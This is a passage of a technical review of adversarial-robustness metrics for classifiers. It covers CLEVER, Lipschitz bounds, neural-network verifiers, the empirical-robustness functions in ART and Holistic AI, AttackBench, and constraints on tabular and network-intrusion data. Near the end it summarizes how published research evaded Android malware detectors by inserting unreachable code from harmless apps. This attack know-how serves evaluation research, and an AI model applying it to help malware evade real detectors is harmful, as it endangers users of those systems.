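Upper bounds on L keep the guarantee valid. On the MNIST networks, LipLP guaranteed about 72% of the exact quotient and ran about 90 times as fast as CLEVER. FastLip guaranteed 61% in two milliseconds. On the synthetic networks, both guaranteed only about a fifth of the exact quotient, much less than LipSDP. These networks are tiny, and Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimators' errors grew during training, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

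Weng and colleagues, much the same group that developed CLEVER, wrote in their 2018 FastLip paper on certified bounds for ReLU networks that CLEVER can handle large networks but is "not a certified lower bound". They therefore agreed with Goodfellow on its formal status but disagreed about how far a user can rely on the estimate. *LipBaB* (2021), which extends exact computation to any ℓ_p norm, also classes CLEVER as a heuristic.

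### The adversarial-distance study of 2024

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov tested CLEVER on larger networks, where computing exact values is infeasible. Their abstract reports that "the certification method [CLEVER] falls short of expectations".

Siedel and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers of similar design. The first had standard training. The second, which they call the robust model, was also trained on blended images, random image transformations and random noise. The third had adversarial training. For each of 500 images, they ran two attacks and kept the smaller distance. One was a gradient attack that takes very small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The other depended on the norm, and for L2 it was the Carlini-Wagner attack.

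They then computed CLEVER scores with the original settings of 500 batches of 1,024 samples. As the radius they used the largest attack distance found for any image. Scores above an image's own attack distance are wrong as lower bounds:

| Model and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L1 | 3.658 | 0.178 | – |
| Standard, L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
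| Standard, L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Robust, L1 | 7.668 | 2.252 | – |
| Robust, L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Robust, L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

For the robust model in L-infinity, more than half of the scores were wrong, and the average score was above the average attack distance. In L1, the scores for the standard model were too low. They averaged about a twentieth of the attack distance, and many were zero. As in the original tests, the percentages are minimum error rates.

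More sampling helped up to a point. For the robust model in L2, the share of wrong scores fell from 36% with 5 batches of 5 samples to 18.5% with 50 batches of 100. The full settings used about 100 times as many samples and took 32 hours instead of 3, but reduced the share only to 17.5%.

Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise inflated the robust model's CLEVER score because CLEVER relies on random samples, and they refer to Goodfellow's mechanism. This fits with CLEVER's use of noisy images as samples, since a model trained on such images may well be flat around them but not in the directions an attacker would choose. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is correct, an ordinary training method can produce a milder version of the effect of a deliberately added staircase.

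They suggest that using each image's own attack distance as the radius might make the scores more precise. This would waste fewer samples on irrelevant regions, but it would also hide errors. CLEVER never returns more than the radius, so no score could exceed the attack distance, however poor the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Evaluators who do this need another way to check the scores.

CLEVER ranked the three models correctly in L2 but compressed the differences between them. The adversarially trained model's attack distance was 12 times the standard model's, while its CLEVER score was 4.5 times as high. The attack distances also showed a difference that accuracy at a fixed budget would barely suggest. The robust model's average L-infinity distance was twice the standard model's, but under a budget of 8/255 their accuracies were 1.4% and 0%. For a reliable lower bound, Siedel and colleagues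 recommend verification methods with guarantees.

### What guaranteed methods can do by 2026

Computing exact Lipschitz constants remains practical only for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis did not expect their method to scale to networks with millions of parameters. Guaranteed upper bounds can be computed for much larger networks. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, computed them for AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, and used the bounds to derive guaranteed distances.

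The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants, so overestimating one layer's constant loosens the whole bound. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues show that the constant is 1/4 for sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, although earlier papers had given 1 for both. In a network with three sigmoid layers, this correction makes the product 64 times smaller and the guaranteed distance 64 times larger. The review also covers tighter methods based on convex optimisation and relaxed integer programming, which require more computation.

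Verifiers can avoid Lipschitz constants. Given an image and a budget ε, a verifier tries either to prove that no change within ε alters the label or to find one that does. By trying several budgets, a user can narrow down the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the verifier runs out of time on one budget, the user can see that it has failed, which is an important practical advantage over CLEVER.

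An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on standard hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which encloses each non-linear unit between linear bounds and combines these into bounds on the network's output. If these output bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds for each. It handles convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, and its developers entered it in every benchmark.

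The 2026 benchmarks include a vision transformer, networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form. Verification has thus moved well beyond its state in 2018, when Weng and colleagues described networks of a few hundred neurons as taking hours per image. But the tools may not be able to prove a useful distance for every image in these benchmarks. The organisers limit each benchmark to six hours in total, so a benchmark with 100 questions allows an average of 3.6 minutes for each.

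Goodfellow's point about finite precision also applies to verifiers. Many of them analyze the network as if it used exact real numbers, but it runs on rounded ones. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample only to the relaxed version.

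In 2026 the organisers therefore required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If an output met the condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the class of an input extremely close to the boundary can still depend on how the computation is done. This problem affects verifiers mostly in borderline cases, whereas CLEVER's score is wrong by a factor of 49 in Goodfellow's staircase example.

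## Empirical robustness as software libraries compute it, 2018 to 2026

Empirical robustness (ER) uses real adversarial examples, so it avoids CLEVER's main weakness. Each distance in the average is a valid upper bound on the minimal perturbation for its input. ER's problems come from which distances a library includes, what it divides them by, and how good the attack was.

### The definitions

For a classifier C, an attack ρ that may cause any change of label, and test inputs x₁ to xₙ, Nicolae and colleagues define ER in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) as

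ER = (1/|I|) Σ_{i∈I} ‖ρ(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖_p / ‖xᵢ‖_p,

where ρ(xᵢ) is the altered input and I contains only the inputs whose predicted label changed. They trace the measure to the DeepFool paper, but their formula differs from the original in several ways. The company Holistic AI publishes another library with the same formula, which Holistic AI's *Metrics* explains, and a different division of labour:

| | DeepFool paper | ART | Holistic AI |
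|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | DeepFool | Chosen by the user by name | None, the user supplies the altered inputs |
| Inputs in the average | The whole test set | Successful attacks only | Successful attacks only |
| Norm | L2 | The attack's own norm, otherwise L2 | Set by the user, L2 by default |
| Divisor | L2 norm of the input | Norm of the input, same p | Norm of the input, same p |

DeepFool's average can cover the whole test set because the algorithm runs until the label changes. Other attacks may stop before the label changes, which leaves no successful perturbation to measure, so ART excludes those inputs. ER would equal the average minimal perturbation an attacker needs only if the attack always succeeded and always found the minimum, though Nicolae and colleagues describe the two as equivalent.

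The norm used by the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) can make two ER values incomparable even when the attacks produce identical changes. If an attack shifts every pixel by 0.1 in an MNIST digit with 100 white pixels of value 1 and 684 black pixels of value 0, the relative size of the change is 0.1/1 = 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8/10 = 0.28 in L2 and 78.4/100 ≈ 0.78 in L1. According to ART's documentation, the function uses the attack's norm setting if there is one and L2 otherwise, so a user can switch norms without noticing.

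The documentation names the variable that holds the list of supported attacks but does not list the attacks. It also does not specify whether the function searches for the smallest budget that works, or what it returns when no attack succeeds, in which case the formula gives zero divided by zero. A user has to look up all three in the source code of the installed version. Nicolae and colleagues promise consistent benchmark results only within the same major and minor version of the toolbox, and ask people to report both version numbers when they publish.

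Holistic AI's function, in *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification*, is easier to check because it is only a few lines long. It takes the original inputs, the altered inputs and the model's predictions for both. It keeps the rows where the prediction changed, divides the norm of the change in each input by the norm of the original row, and averages the results. If no prediction changed, it returns 0.0.

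The worked example in the code has two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and increases every value by 10%. Only the first prediction changes, so the result is 0.1. The result would still be 0.1 if the second input had been increased by 90% without changing its prediction, because the function ignores failed attacks of any size.

The code also accepts only integers for the norm. NumPy, the numerical library it uses, represents infinity as a floating-point number, so requesting the L-infinity norm produces an error. This is a serious limitation because many adversarial attacks use that norm.

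Both libraries, like the DeepFool paper, count a change to an input as a successful attack even if it corrects the model's mistake. Holistic AI's example for a separate function, adversarial accuracy, includes a corrected mistake. The true labels of four inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, and the model predicts 1, 0, 0, 1. The attack changes the first prediction to 0 and the third to 1. Adversarial accuracy counts only the three inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and two of them are still classified correctly afterwards. ER would average the changes to the first and third inputs, even though the attack corrected the third prediction.

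### Only successes count

Suppose an attack fools model A on all 100 test inputs with changes of relative size 0.10. The same attack fools model B on only 10 of the 100, with changes of 0.05, and model C on none:

| Model | Inputs fooled | Relative size of the changes | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 of 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 of 100 | – | 0.0 in Holistic AI's library |

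ER ranks the three models in the wrong order for almost any practical purpose. According to Holistic AI's documentation, a score of 0 means that no prediction changed, and a higher score means a more robust model. Sorting models by this score therefore puts a model whose predictions never changed under attack in last place.

Ranking A above B is partly justified, because at a budget of 0.07 A still classifies all 100 inputs as before and B only 90. At a budget of 0.10, however, A fails on all 100 inputs, while B still classifies 90 as before. Neither model is better at every budget, but ER reflects only the ten inputs on which B is worse. Adversarial severity has the same flaw when reported without adversarial frequency.

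As with adversarial severity, a weak attack can push ER in either direction. Suppose five inputs have a true relative distance of 0.02 and five have 0.20. A perfect attack gives an ER of 0.11. A weak attack that needs 0.03 for each of the first five and fails on the rest gives an ER of 0.03, because ER leaves out the failures. The weak attack makes the model look almost four times as fragile, so ER is not an upper bound on the average true relative distance over the test set.

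One number can't show both how often an attack works and how much it has to change the input. Dividing the success rate by the average perturbation, so that higher values mean a weaker model, gives 10 for A and 2 for B, which is the more sensible order. But a model that fails on 10% of inputs with an average perturbation of 0.01 also gets 10, and it has little in common with A.

### Attacks that spend their whole budget

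Cinà and colleagues divide attacks into two families. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. A fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM, looks for the most damaging change within a given size limit. Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the change, so ER computed with them mostly measures the limit.

If one model fails when pixels shift by 0.001 and another fails only at 0.09, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 fools both, provided the direction it picks is good enough. On images whose brightest pixel is 1, both models then get an ER of 0.1 in L-infinity. If the evaluator raises the budget to 0.3, both get 0.3 and appear three times as robust, although only the attack's setting has changed. Attacks that take many small steps have the same problem, since the loss usually keeps rising towards the edge of the permitted region.

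The usual fix is to search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each input. Cinà and colleagues gave every fixed-budget attack ten runs per image. They started at a budget of 1 in L2, or 1/255 in L-infinity, and halved it after a success or doubled it after a failure. Once they had one budget that worked and one that didn't, they ran a binary search between the two.

If the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds is 0.3, the L2 search tries 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then 0.375, 0.3125, 0.281, 0.297, 0.305, 0.301 and 0.299. The smallest success it finds is about 0.301, so ten runs get within 0.3% of the true value. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. It makes each run weaker, because the ten runs share one allowance of model evaluations.

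Of the libraries they compared, only AdvLib lets fixed-budget attacks use a different budget for each image in a batch, which makes the search easier to run. With the others, an evaluator has to process images separately or group those that need the same budget.

Holistic AI's function accepts any altered inputs, so all of this is up to the user. If someone only has finished adversarial examples from a fixed-budget attack, a partial fix that takes little computation is to shrink each change along the straight line back to the original until the label is about to revert. In the example above, this would recover distances near 0.001 and 0.09. Each change keeps the direction the attack chose for a larger budget, so a shorter change may exist in another direction.

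### Dividing by the size of the input

A shift of length 0.2 has a relative size of 0.2/5 = 0.04 at the point (3, 4) and 0.2/0.1 = 2 at the point (0.1, 0), so the same shift contributes 50 times as much to ER at the second point. If 99 inputs have norm 5 and one has norm 0.1, and the attack moves each by 0.2, ER is about 0.06, and the small input accounts for about a third of it.

The norm of an input depends on where the origin is, and for many kinds of data the origin is a matter of convention. Take the linear detector from the first section, 3a + 4b − 5, at the point (3, 4). The nearest boundary point is at distance 4, so the relative size is 4/5 = 0.8. Now subtract 3 from every value of a and 3.5 from every value of b, and adjust the detector's constant so that it makes the same decisions:

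3a′ + 4b′ + 18.

The input is now (0, 0.5). The score is still 20 and the distance is still 4, but the relative size is 8, even though neither the model nor what an attacker could do to it has changed. Multiplying every feature by the same factor leaves the relative size unchanged because the factor cancels, but different factors for different features don't cancel, which matters for tabular data.

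In ART, two teams can easily test the same model with the same attack and report different ER values by accident, because the result depends on where the data is centred. ART's classifier objects accept a pair of values, one to subtract from the inputs and one to divide them by, and apply both before every prediction. ER divides by the norm of the raw input if the classifier object does the centring, but by the norm of the centred input if the user centres the data first.

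Centring the data also makes ER give the most weight to the most ordinary inputs, because those closest to the mean have the smallest norms and so the largest relative distances. An input exactly at the mean has norm zero, so in Holistic AI's code a successful attack on it causes a division by zero. NumPy returns infinity, which makes the average over the whole test set infinite.

The fault is mildest for photographs measured in L-infinity. Their brightest pixel is usually close to 1, so the division changes little and ER is nearly an absolute distance. A constant divisor is safer for other data. The documentation page *Robustness metrics* describes a library that scales the average L2 distance by the range of pixel values and by the number of pixels. Both are the same for every image of a given size, so the results don't depend on whether a photograph is dark.

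### What a mean hides

ER is a mean, so it can favour a model with some very fragile inputs, even if every attack succeeds, finds the true minimum and uses a sensible scale. Reporting the median instead doesn't always help. Suppose one model has 95 inputs at distance 0.10 and five at 0.001, and another has all 100 at 0.09. The first model has the higher mean (0.095) and the higher median (0.10). But an attacker who can choose which input to alter needs a change of only 0.001 against the first model, compared with 0.09 against the second.

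The 5% quantile of the distances is 0.001 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, which shows that much smaller perturbations can change the first model's predictions on its most fragile inputs. Low quantiles like this are noisier than a mean. With 100 test inputs, the 5% quantile depends on about five of them, so evaluators who care about the most fragile inputs need larger test sets.

### How much the attack matters

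The *AttackBench* score, called optimality, compares each attack with the smallest distances that any of the attacks found. It is computed from the curve of a model's accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. The area under this curve up to a limit L is the average of min(d, L) over the test set, where d is the distance found for each input. This is because an input counts as correct for every budget below its distance d.

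Cinà and colleagues set L to the largest of the best-known distances. Optimality is then the attack's reduction in the area divided by the reduction that the best-known distances achieve. Suppose the best-known distances for two images are 0.1 and 0.3, so L = 0.3, and an attack finds 0.2 and 0.4. The attack's distance is 0.1 below L for the first image and above L for the second, so only the first image counts towards its reduction. The best-known distances are 0.2 below L for the first image and equal to L for the second. The attack's optimality is therefore 0.1/0.2, or 50%, and its average distance is 0.3, compared with a best-known average of 0.2.

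The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If we add a third image with a best-known distance of 10, and the attack finds 10.1, the attack's optimality rises to 99%, even though it still overshoots by 0.1 on every image. Optimality compares attacks only with one another, so an attack can score 100% without finding the true minimum.

On CIFAR-10 in L2, DDN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the direction and the length of its change separately, had an average optimality of 92.9% over five networks, far above DeepFool's. The averages conceal how much the result depends on the network. Here are five attacks on two of the networks, one without any defence and one with a defence that obscures its gradients:

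| Attack and source | Success, undefended | Optimality, undefended | Time, undefended | Success, obscured gradients | Optimality, obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 100% | 98.0% | 262 s | 100% | 83.2% |
| APGD, original code | 100% | 97.9% | 397 s | 100% | 92.8% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 100% | 67.2% | 21 s | 100% | 0.9% |
| DeepFool, ART | 78.1% | 47.9% | 297 s | 92.6% | 0.8% |
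| FGSM, ART | 98.6% | 45.1% | 29 s | 99.1% | 37.8% |

APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. FGSM and APGD are fixed-budget attacks, and their results come from the search described above.

The last two columns show that ER computed with DeepFool can be misleading even when the attack succeeds on most images. Both versions of DeepFool fooled the defended network on more than 90% of images, but their optimality was below 1%. This means that almost all the successful changes were about as large as L, the distance that the best attacks needed for the hardest image, or larger. ER would average these changes and make the defence look excellent. FGSM, the crudest attack in the table, did far better than DeepFool on this network, although it did worse on the undefended one.

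A likely reason is that DeepFool sets the length of each step by dividing the margin by the gradient norm, so an unrepresentative gradient gives the step the wrong length as well as the wrong direction. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, which separates step size from gradient size. None of the top attacks uses a fixed step size.

Some entries in these detailed results don't fit the definition of optimality. On another defended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD succeeded on only 7.6% of images, using one model evaluation and no gradients, but its listed optimality is 70.9% when the formula should give a value close to zero. The DeepFool figures look more trustworthy because three separate implementations scored between 0.8% and 1.2% on the network with obscured gradients.

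The gap between implementations can be much wider for APGD than for DeepFool. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code averaged 90.9% optimality and ART's version 25.6%. On one network, the scores were 97% and 3%. Cinà and colleagues found that ART's version starts from five random points by default and the original from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 model evaluations allowed before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets. Without this cap, the gap might be smaller, but the evaluation would take longer.

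A library's version of an attack can outperform the original code. For L2 attacks on ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% and the original scored 36.2%. The two versions use different loss functions by default. An ER value labeled "APGD" could come from either one.

No attack reached an average of 100% in any norm, so the best estimate for each image comes from running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds on *AttackBench* to choose which attacks to combine. It greedily selects groups from a pool of minimum-norm attacks for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity at three levels of computing effort. On most models, these groups matched or exceeded the optimality of AutoAttack at all three levels, and their advantage generally grew with more model evaluations.

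### The case for ER

ER is quick to compute if the attack is fast. On the undefended network, Foolbox's DeepFool took 21 seconds, compared with 262 for DDN. The speed also depends on the implementation. ART's DeepFool took 297 seconds and found much larger perturbations.

Unlike LLS and CLEVER, ER also works on models without gradients. Nicolae and colleagues describe attacks such as ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and a classifier object in ART that wraps any Python function. An evaluator can therefore attack a decision tree or a model on someone else's server and compute ER from the results. For ensembles of decision trees, ART also includes a verifier that returns an average robustness bound. This bound is an absolute distance, so it should be reported with the raw attack distances rather than with ER.

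Each value in the ER average also comes with an input that changes the model's decision, which a CLEVER score does not provide. Someone who doubts an ER result can check that these inputs are valid and run the model on them.

Most of the faults disappear when a minimum-norm attack succeeds on every input and the inputs have a common unit, a meaningful zero and similar norms. ER then averages the right quantity and is essentially DeepFool's original measure with a newer attack. Image classifiers often come close to meeting these conditions, though the mean can still hide the most fragile inputs.

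### Reporting that repairs most of the faults

The main fix is to keep failed attacks in the results as *censored* values. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit, as with the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends. If an attack searched up to a relative size of 0.20 and found nothing, its distance for that input is "above 0.20".

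Quantiles can handle such values without any guesswork, because the failures simply go to the end of the sorted list. A mean needs a convention, and the natural one is to count each failure as the limit itself. This is the area under the accuracy curve from *AttackBench*. For models A and B, with a search limit of 0.20, the results would be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 10% |
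| ER | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5% quantile | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.10 | above 0.20 |
| Mean with failures counted as 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.185 |

A reader can now see that B is much harder to attack on most inputs and easier on a few. The sizes here are relative to match the earlier example, but for real data it would be better to report absolute distances with the norm and units.

The mean in the last row depends on the search limit. If the limit had been 0.10, the mean would be 0.10 for A and 0.095 for B, and their order would reverse. Evaluators should therefore state the limit and use the same one for every model.

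A failed attack is also weaker evidence about the model than survival is about a patient, because the patient did live that long, whereas the attack may have missed a nearby adversarial example. Cinà and colleagues therefore check whether attacks succeed with no limit on the size of the change. An attack should then always succeed, because it could turn the image into a different one, so a success rate below 100% suggests a fault in the attack or how it was used. ART's DeepFool had a rate below 100% on the CIFAR-10 networks. An evaluator who sees such a result should try another attack before treating the failures as robustness.

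Censoring is harder to handle when the limit differs between inputs, for instance because the attack ran out of time. Survival analysis has standard methods for this, but they require the stopping point to be unrelated to the distance. That is doubtful if an attack tends to run out of time on the hardest inputs.

HEART (2024), a library related to ART, has a function that returns the accuracy on clean inputs, the accuracy under attack and the average perturbation over all inputs, including those where the attack fails. The two accuracies are a clear improvement on ER alone. The average is harder to interpret, because it depends on what the attack returns when it fails. If it returns the original input, each failure adds a zero, and model B's average falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

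For each class, another HEART function computes the share of successful changes larger than each of a series of sizes. The resulting curves show fragile classes and the low end of the distribution, which a mean hides. The function leaves out failed attacks, so every curve with any positive change starts at 100%, whether the attack succeeded on one input of the class or on all of them. The default series has 100 sizes, evenly spaced from zero to one unit above the largest change. If the largest change is 0.1, only about ten sizes fall in the range where the curve can drop, so a user with small perturbations needs a finer series.

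## Problems found when the measures moved to non-image data, 2018 to 2025

Images have several properties that make the distance between two inputs meaningful. All pixels share one unit, brightness, and one fixed range, usually 0 to 255. The brightness levels are close enough together to treat as continuous, and a small change to the pixels is usually hard to see. A row in a table or a record of a network connection often has none of these properties. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that tables mix categories with numbers, the numbers have different ranges, and people can easily spot an altered value.

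Software can still compute a number for such data, and nothing in the number shows that these properties are missing.

### Scaling

A connection record might contain a duration in seconds, a number of bytes and a flag for a failed login. Before training, developers usually put these features on comparable scales. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in the training data to 0 and the largest to 1. Standardisation subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

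Suppose 1% of records have a flag. Under min-max scaling, flipping it is a perturbation of size 1. The flag's standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995, so under standardisation the same flip has a size of about 10. A flag present in half of the records has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it has a size of only 2. Standardisation thus makes the rare flag look five times as hard to flip as the common one, although an attacker may find both equally easy.

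The choice of scaling can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose an attacker can fool the first model only by flipping the rare flag, and the second only by changing the duration by 60% of its range. Suppose also that the duration's standard deviation is 5% of its range. Under min-max scaling, the distances are 1 and 0.6, so the first model looks more robust. Under standardisation, they are 10 and 12, so the second looks more robust.

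Min-max scaling also depends on the most extreme record in the training data. If durations run from 0 to 1,000 seconds, adding 100 seconds counts as a perturbation of 0.1. A single connection of 100,000 seconds in the training data would reduce that to 0.001.

LLS and CLEVER have the same problem. Dividing a feature by its standard deviation multiplies its gradient by that standard deviation, so the rare flag's contribution to the loss gradient is ten times smaller under standardisation than under min-max scaling. A CLEVER radius of 5 covers the full range of every min-max scaled feature but is only half the distance needed to flip the rare flag after standardisation. ER's division by the size of the input does not correct for this.

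Attack budgets also need to be chosen carefully. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scaled the numerical features of 11 datasets to between 0 and 1 and tested budgets from 0.01 to 1. A budget of 1 in L-infinity is not small, because it lets an attack move every feature from its minimum to its maximum.

### Categories

Models need numbers, so developers have to encode categories such as the protocol of a connection. Integer codes might set TCP to 0, UDP to 1 and ICMP to 2. One-hot codes use a separate yes/no column for each category, with a 1 in exactly one of them. The L2 cost of changing the protocol depends on this choice. The last row assumes that 90% of connections use TCP, 9% UDP and 1% ICMP:

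| Encoding | TCP to UDP | TCP to ICMP |
|---|---|---|
| Integer codes | 1 | 2 |
| One-hot codes | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| One-hot codes, standardised | 4.83 | 10.59 |

Integer codes put UDP between the other two protocols only because someone listed them in that order. He and colleagues used one-hot codes in 2024 to remove this artificial order, but these codes treat all categories as equally different.

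Both encodings also allow meaningless values. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) notes that FGSM may add 0.1 to a yes/no feature instead of flipping it. Suppose an attack lowers the TCP column from 1 to 0.6 and raises the UDP column from 0 to 0.4. If the model changes its decision, ER counts this as a successful attack at an L2 distance of 0.57. But no connection is 60% TCP, and rounding the columns restores the original record. A real change from TCP to UDP has an L2 distance of 1.41 and might not change the decision.

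### Features that depend on each other

An attack on an image can change each pixel independently, but many features in a table are calculated from others. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet length of 500 bytes. If a detector stops raising an alarm when the mean falls to 450, an ordinary attack lowers the mean by 50 and leaves the other two features unchanged. The result is impossible, because 10 packets with a mean of 450 bytes contain 4,500 bytes, not 5,000.

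An attacker who needs to send all of the original data could add empty packets of 40 bytes each. One packet lowers the mean packet size to 5,040/11 ≈ 458, which is not enough to cross the boundary. Two lower it to 5,080/12 ≈ 423, which overshoots the boundary because the attacker can add only whole packets. If the features have ranges of 1,500 bytes for the mean, 1,000,000 for total bytes and 1,000 for packets, the min-max distance is 0.033 for the ordinary attack and 0.051 for the feasible change.

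Real datasets can have many such rules. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists 360 linear constraints on the 756 features of a botnet dataset and nine non-linear constraints on the 28 features of a credit-scoring dataset.

A model can become arbitrarily fragile by all three measures without changing its decision on any valid record. NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset of network connections, has two rates that must sum to 1, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020). Adding the term 100(s + d − 1) to a detector's score, where s and d are those rates, changes no decision on a valid record because the term is zero for all of them. But lowering both rates by 0.01 now lowers the score by 2. If the margin was 2, an attack needs an L2 change of only about 0.014, and the steep gradient lowers the CLEVER score and raises local loss sensitivity.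 No attacker can use this weakness, because the software that extracts the features always produces rates that sum to 1.

### Fixed features and real objects

Some features cannot change without defeating the attacker's purpose. The 2020 paper on intrusion detection treats the protocol, service and connection flag as fixed, because changing them would stop the traffic from working. After one-hot encoding, it counts 93 fixed features and 29 changeable ones, which it allows only to increase. If every coordinate of the loss gradient had the same size, the L2 norm over the changeable features would be 49% of the norm over all 122 features, which local loss sensitivity (LLS) uses.

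Many published adversarial examples break the rules that valid data must follow. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, starting only from malicious traffic. They rounded the yes/no features, then checked that each record had exactly one protocol and a service and flag allowed by that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack. The filter they describe doesn't compare byte counts or rates with each other, so some of the examples that passed may also have been impossible. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* also found a large proportion of invalid examples that were unlikely to lead to real attacks.

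*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) requires each record to have non-negative values, whole numbers of packets and bytes, and no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes. It states that meeting these rules does not guarantee that an attacker could produce the flow.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors a model receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs. Software turns a program into a feature vector, but usually nothing can turn an arbitrary vector back into a program. They prove that a successful change within the feature-space constraints is necessary but not sufficient for an attack with a real object. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can make every permitted feature change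 in a real object. Images nearly meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately.

In programs, one intended change often causes others. Adding a function call may require valid parameters and imported code, which alter further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*, and they may help or hinder the attack. If inserting one intended yes/no feature also adds 15 others, the L2 norm of the change is √16 = 4 instead of 1, although the attacker made only one insertion.

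They tested this on DREBIN, a linear detector that represents each Android app by yes/no features such as its permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs. Every malicious app that a detector had caught evaded it after these changes, except for apps on which their code-analysis tool failed. Modifying the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

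Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, but general statistics of the altered apps differed little between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that ℓ_p distances overestimate Sec-SVM's robustness. The feature distance was measured correctly, but it did not reflect the attacker's work.

Feasible changes are a subset of all changes, so the smallest feasible perturbation is at least as large as the smallest unrestricted one. A proven lower bound on the unrestricted distance therefore still holds for feasible changes, though it may be too small to be useful. An attack distance is an upper bound on the feasible distance only if the altered input is feasible. ER therefore loses one of its main advantages, that each value comes with an input that really changes the decision.

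### How constraints reverse a ranking

Suppose the nearest boundary of model A is 0.1 away, but only through a feature that nobody can change. Without that feature, it is 5 away. Model B's boundary is 0.5 away in both cases:

| | Any change | Feasible changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More robust model | B, by a factor of 5 | A, by a factor of 10 |

All three measures can rank models wrongly when an attacker can't change one of the features. For example, two linear models both have a margin of 1 on the same input. Model A has a weight of 10 on the fixed feature and 0.2 on a changeable one, and model B has weights of 0 and 2. With a perfect L2 attack, B has the higher ER. CLEVER would also be higher for B, at about 0.5 compared with 0.1 for A, since each model's slope is the same everywhere. The norm of the logistic loss gradient is 2.69 for A and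 0.54 for B, so B also ranks as more robust on LLS. But an attacker can fool B more easily than A. Agreement between the measures is not evidence that the ranking is right, because all three are based on the assumption that every feature can change.

Simonetto and colleagues found evidence that ignoring the constraints matters for trained networks. They compared accuracy under attacks that ignore the constraints with accuracy under attacks that respect them, for five neural architectures on datasets from finance, healthcare and security. With standard training, the two accuracies were unrelated. With adversarial training and extra synthetic data, they were linearly related for only three of the architectures. The researchers measured accuracy within a perturbation budget rather than minimal distances, but a minimal distance computed without the constraints has the same defect.

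Grini and colleagues say that ignoring constraints exaggerates a model's vulnerability, while Simonetto and colleagues say that it exaggerates robustness. The difference probably comes from how invalid examples are handled. If an evaluator counts them as successful attacks, the model looks too fragile. In the system that Simonetto and colleagues describe, a check rejects invalid inputs, so an attack that ignores the constraints often fails, and the model looks robust until someone uses a better attack.

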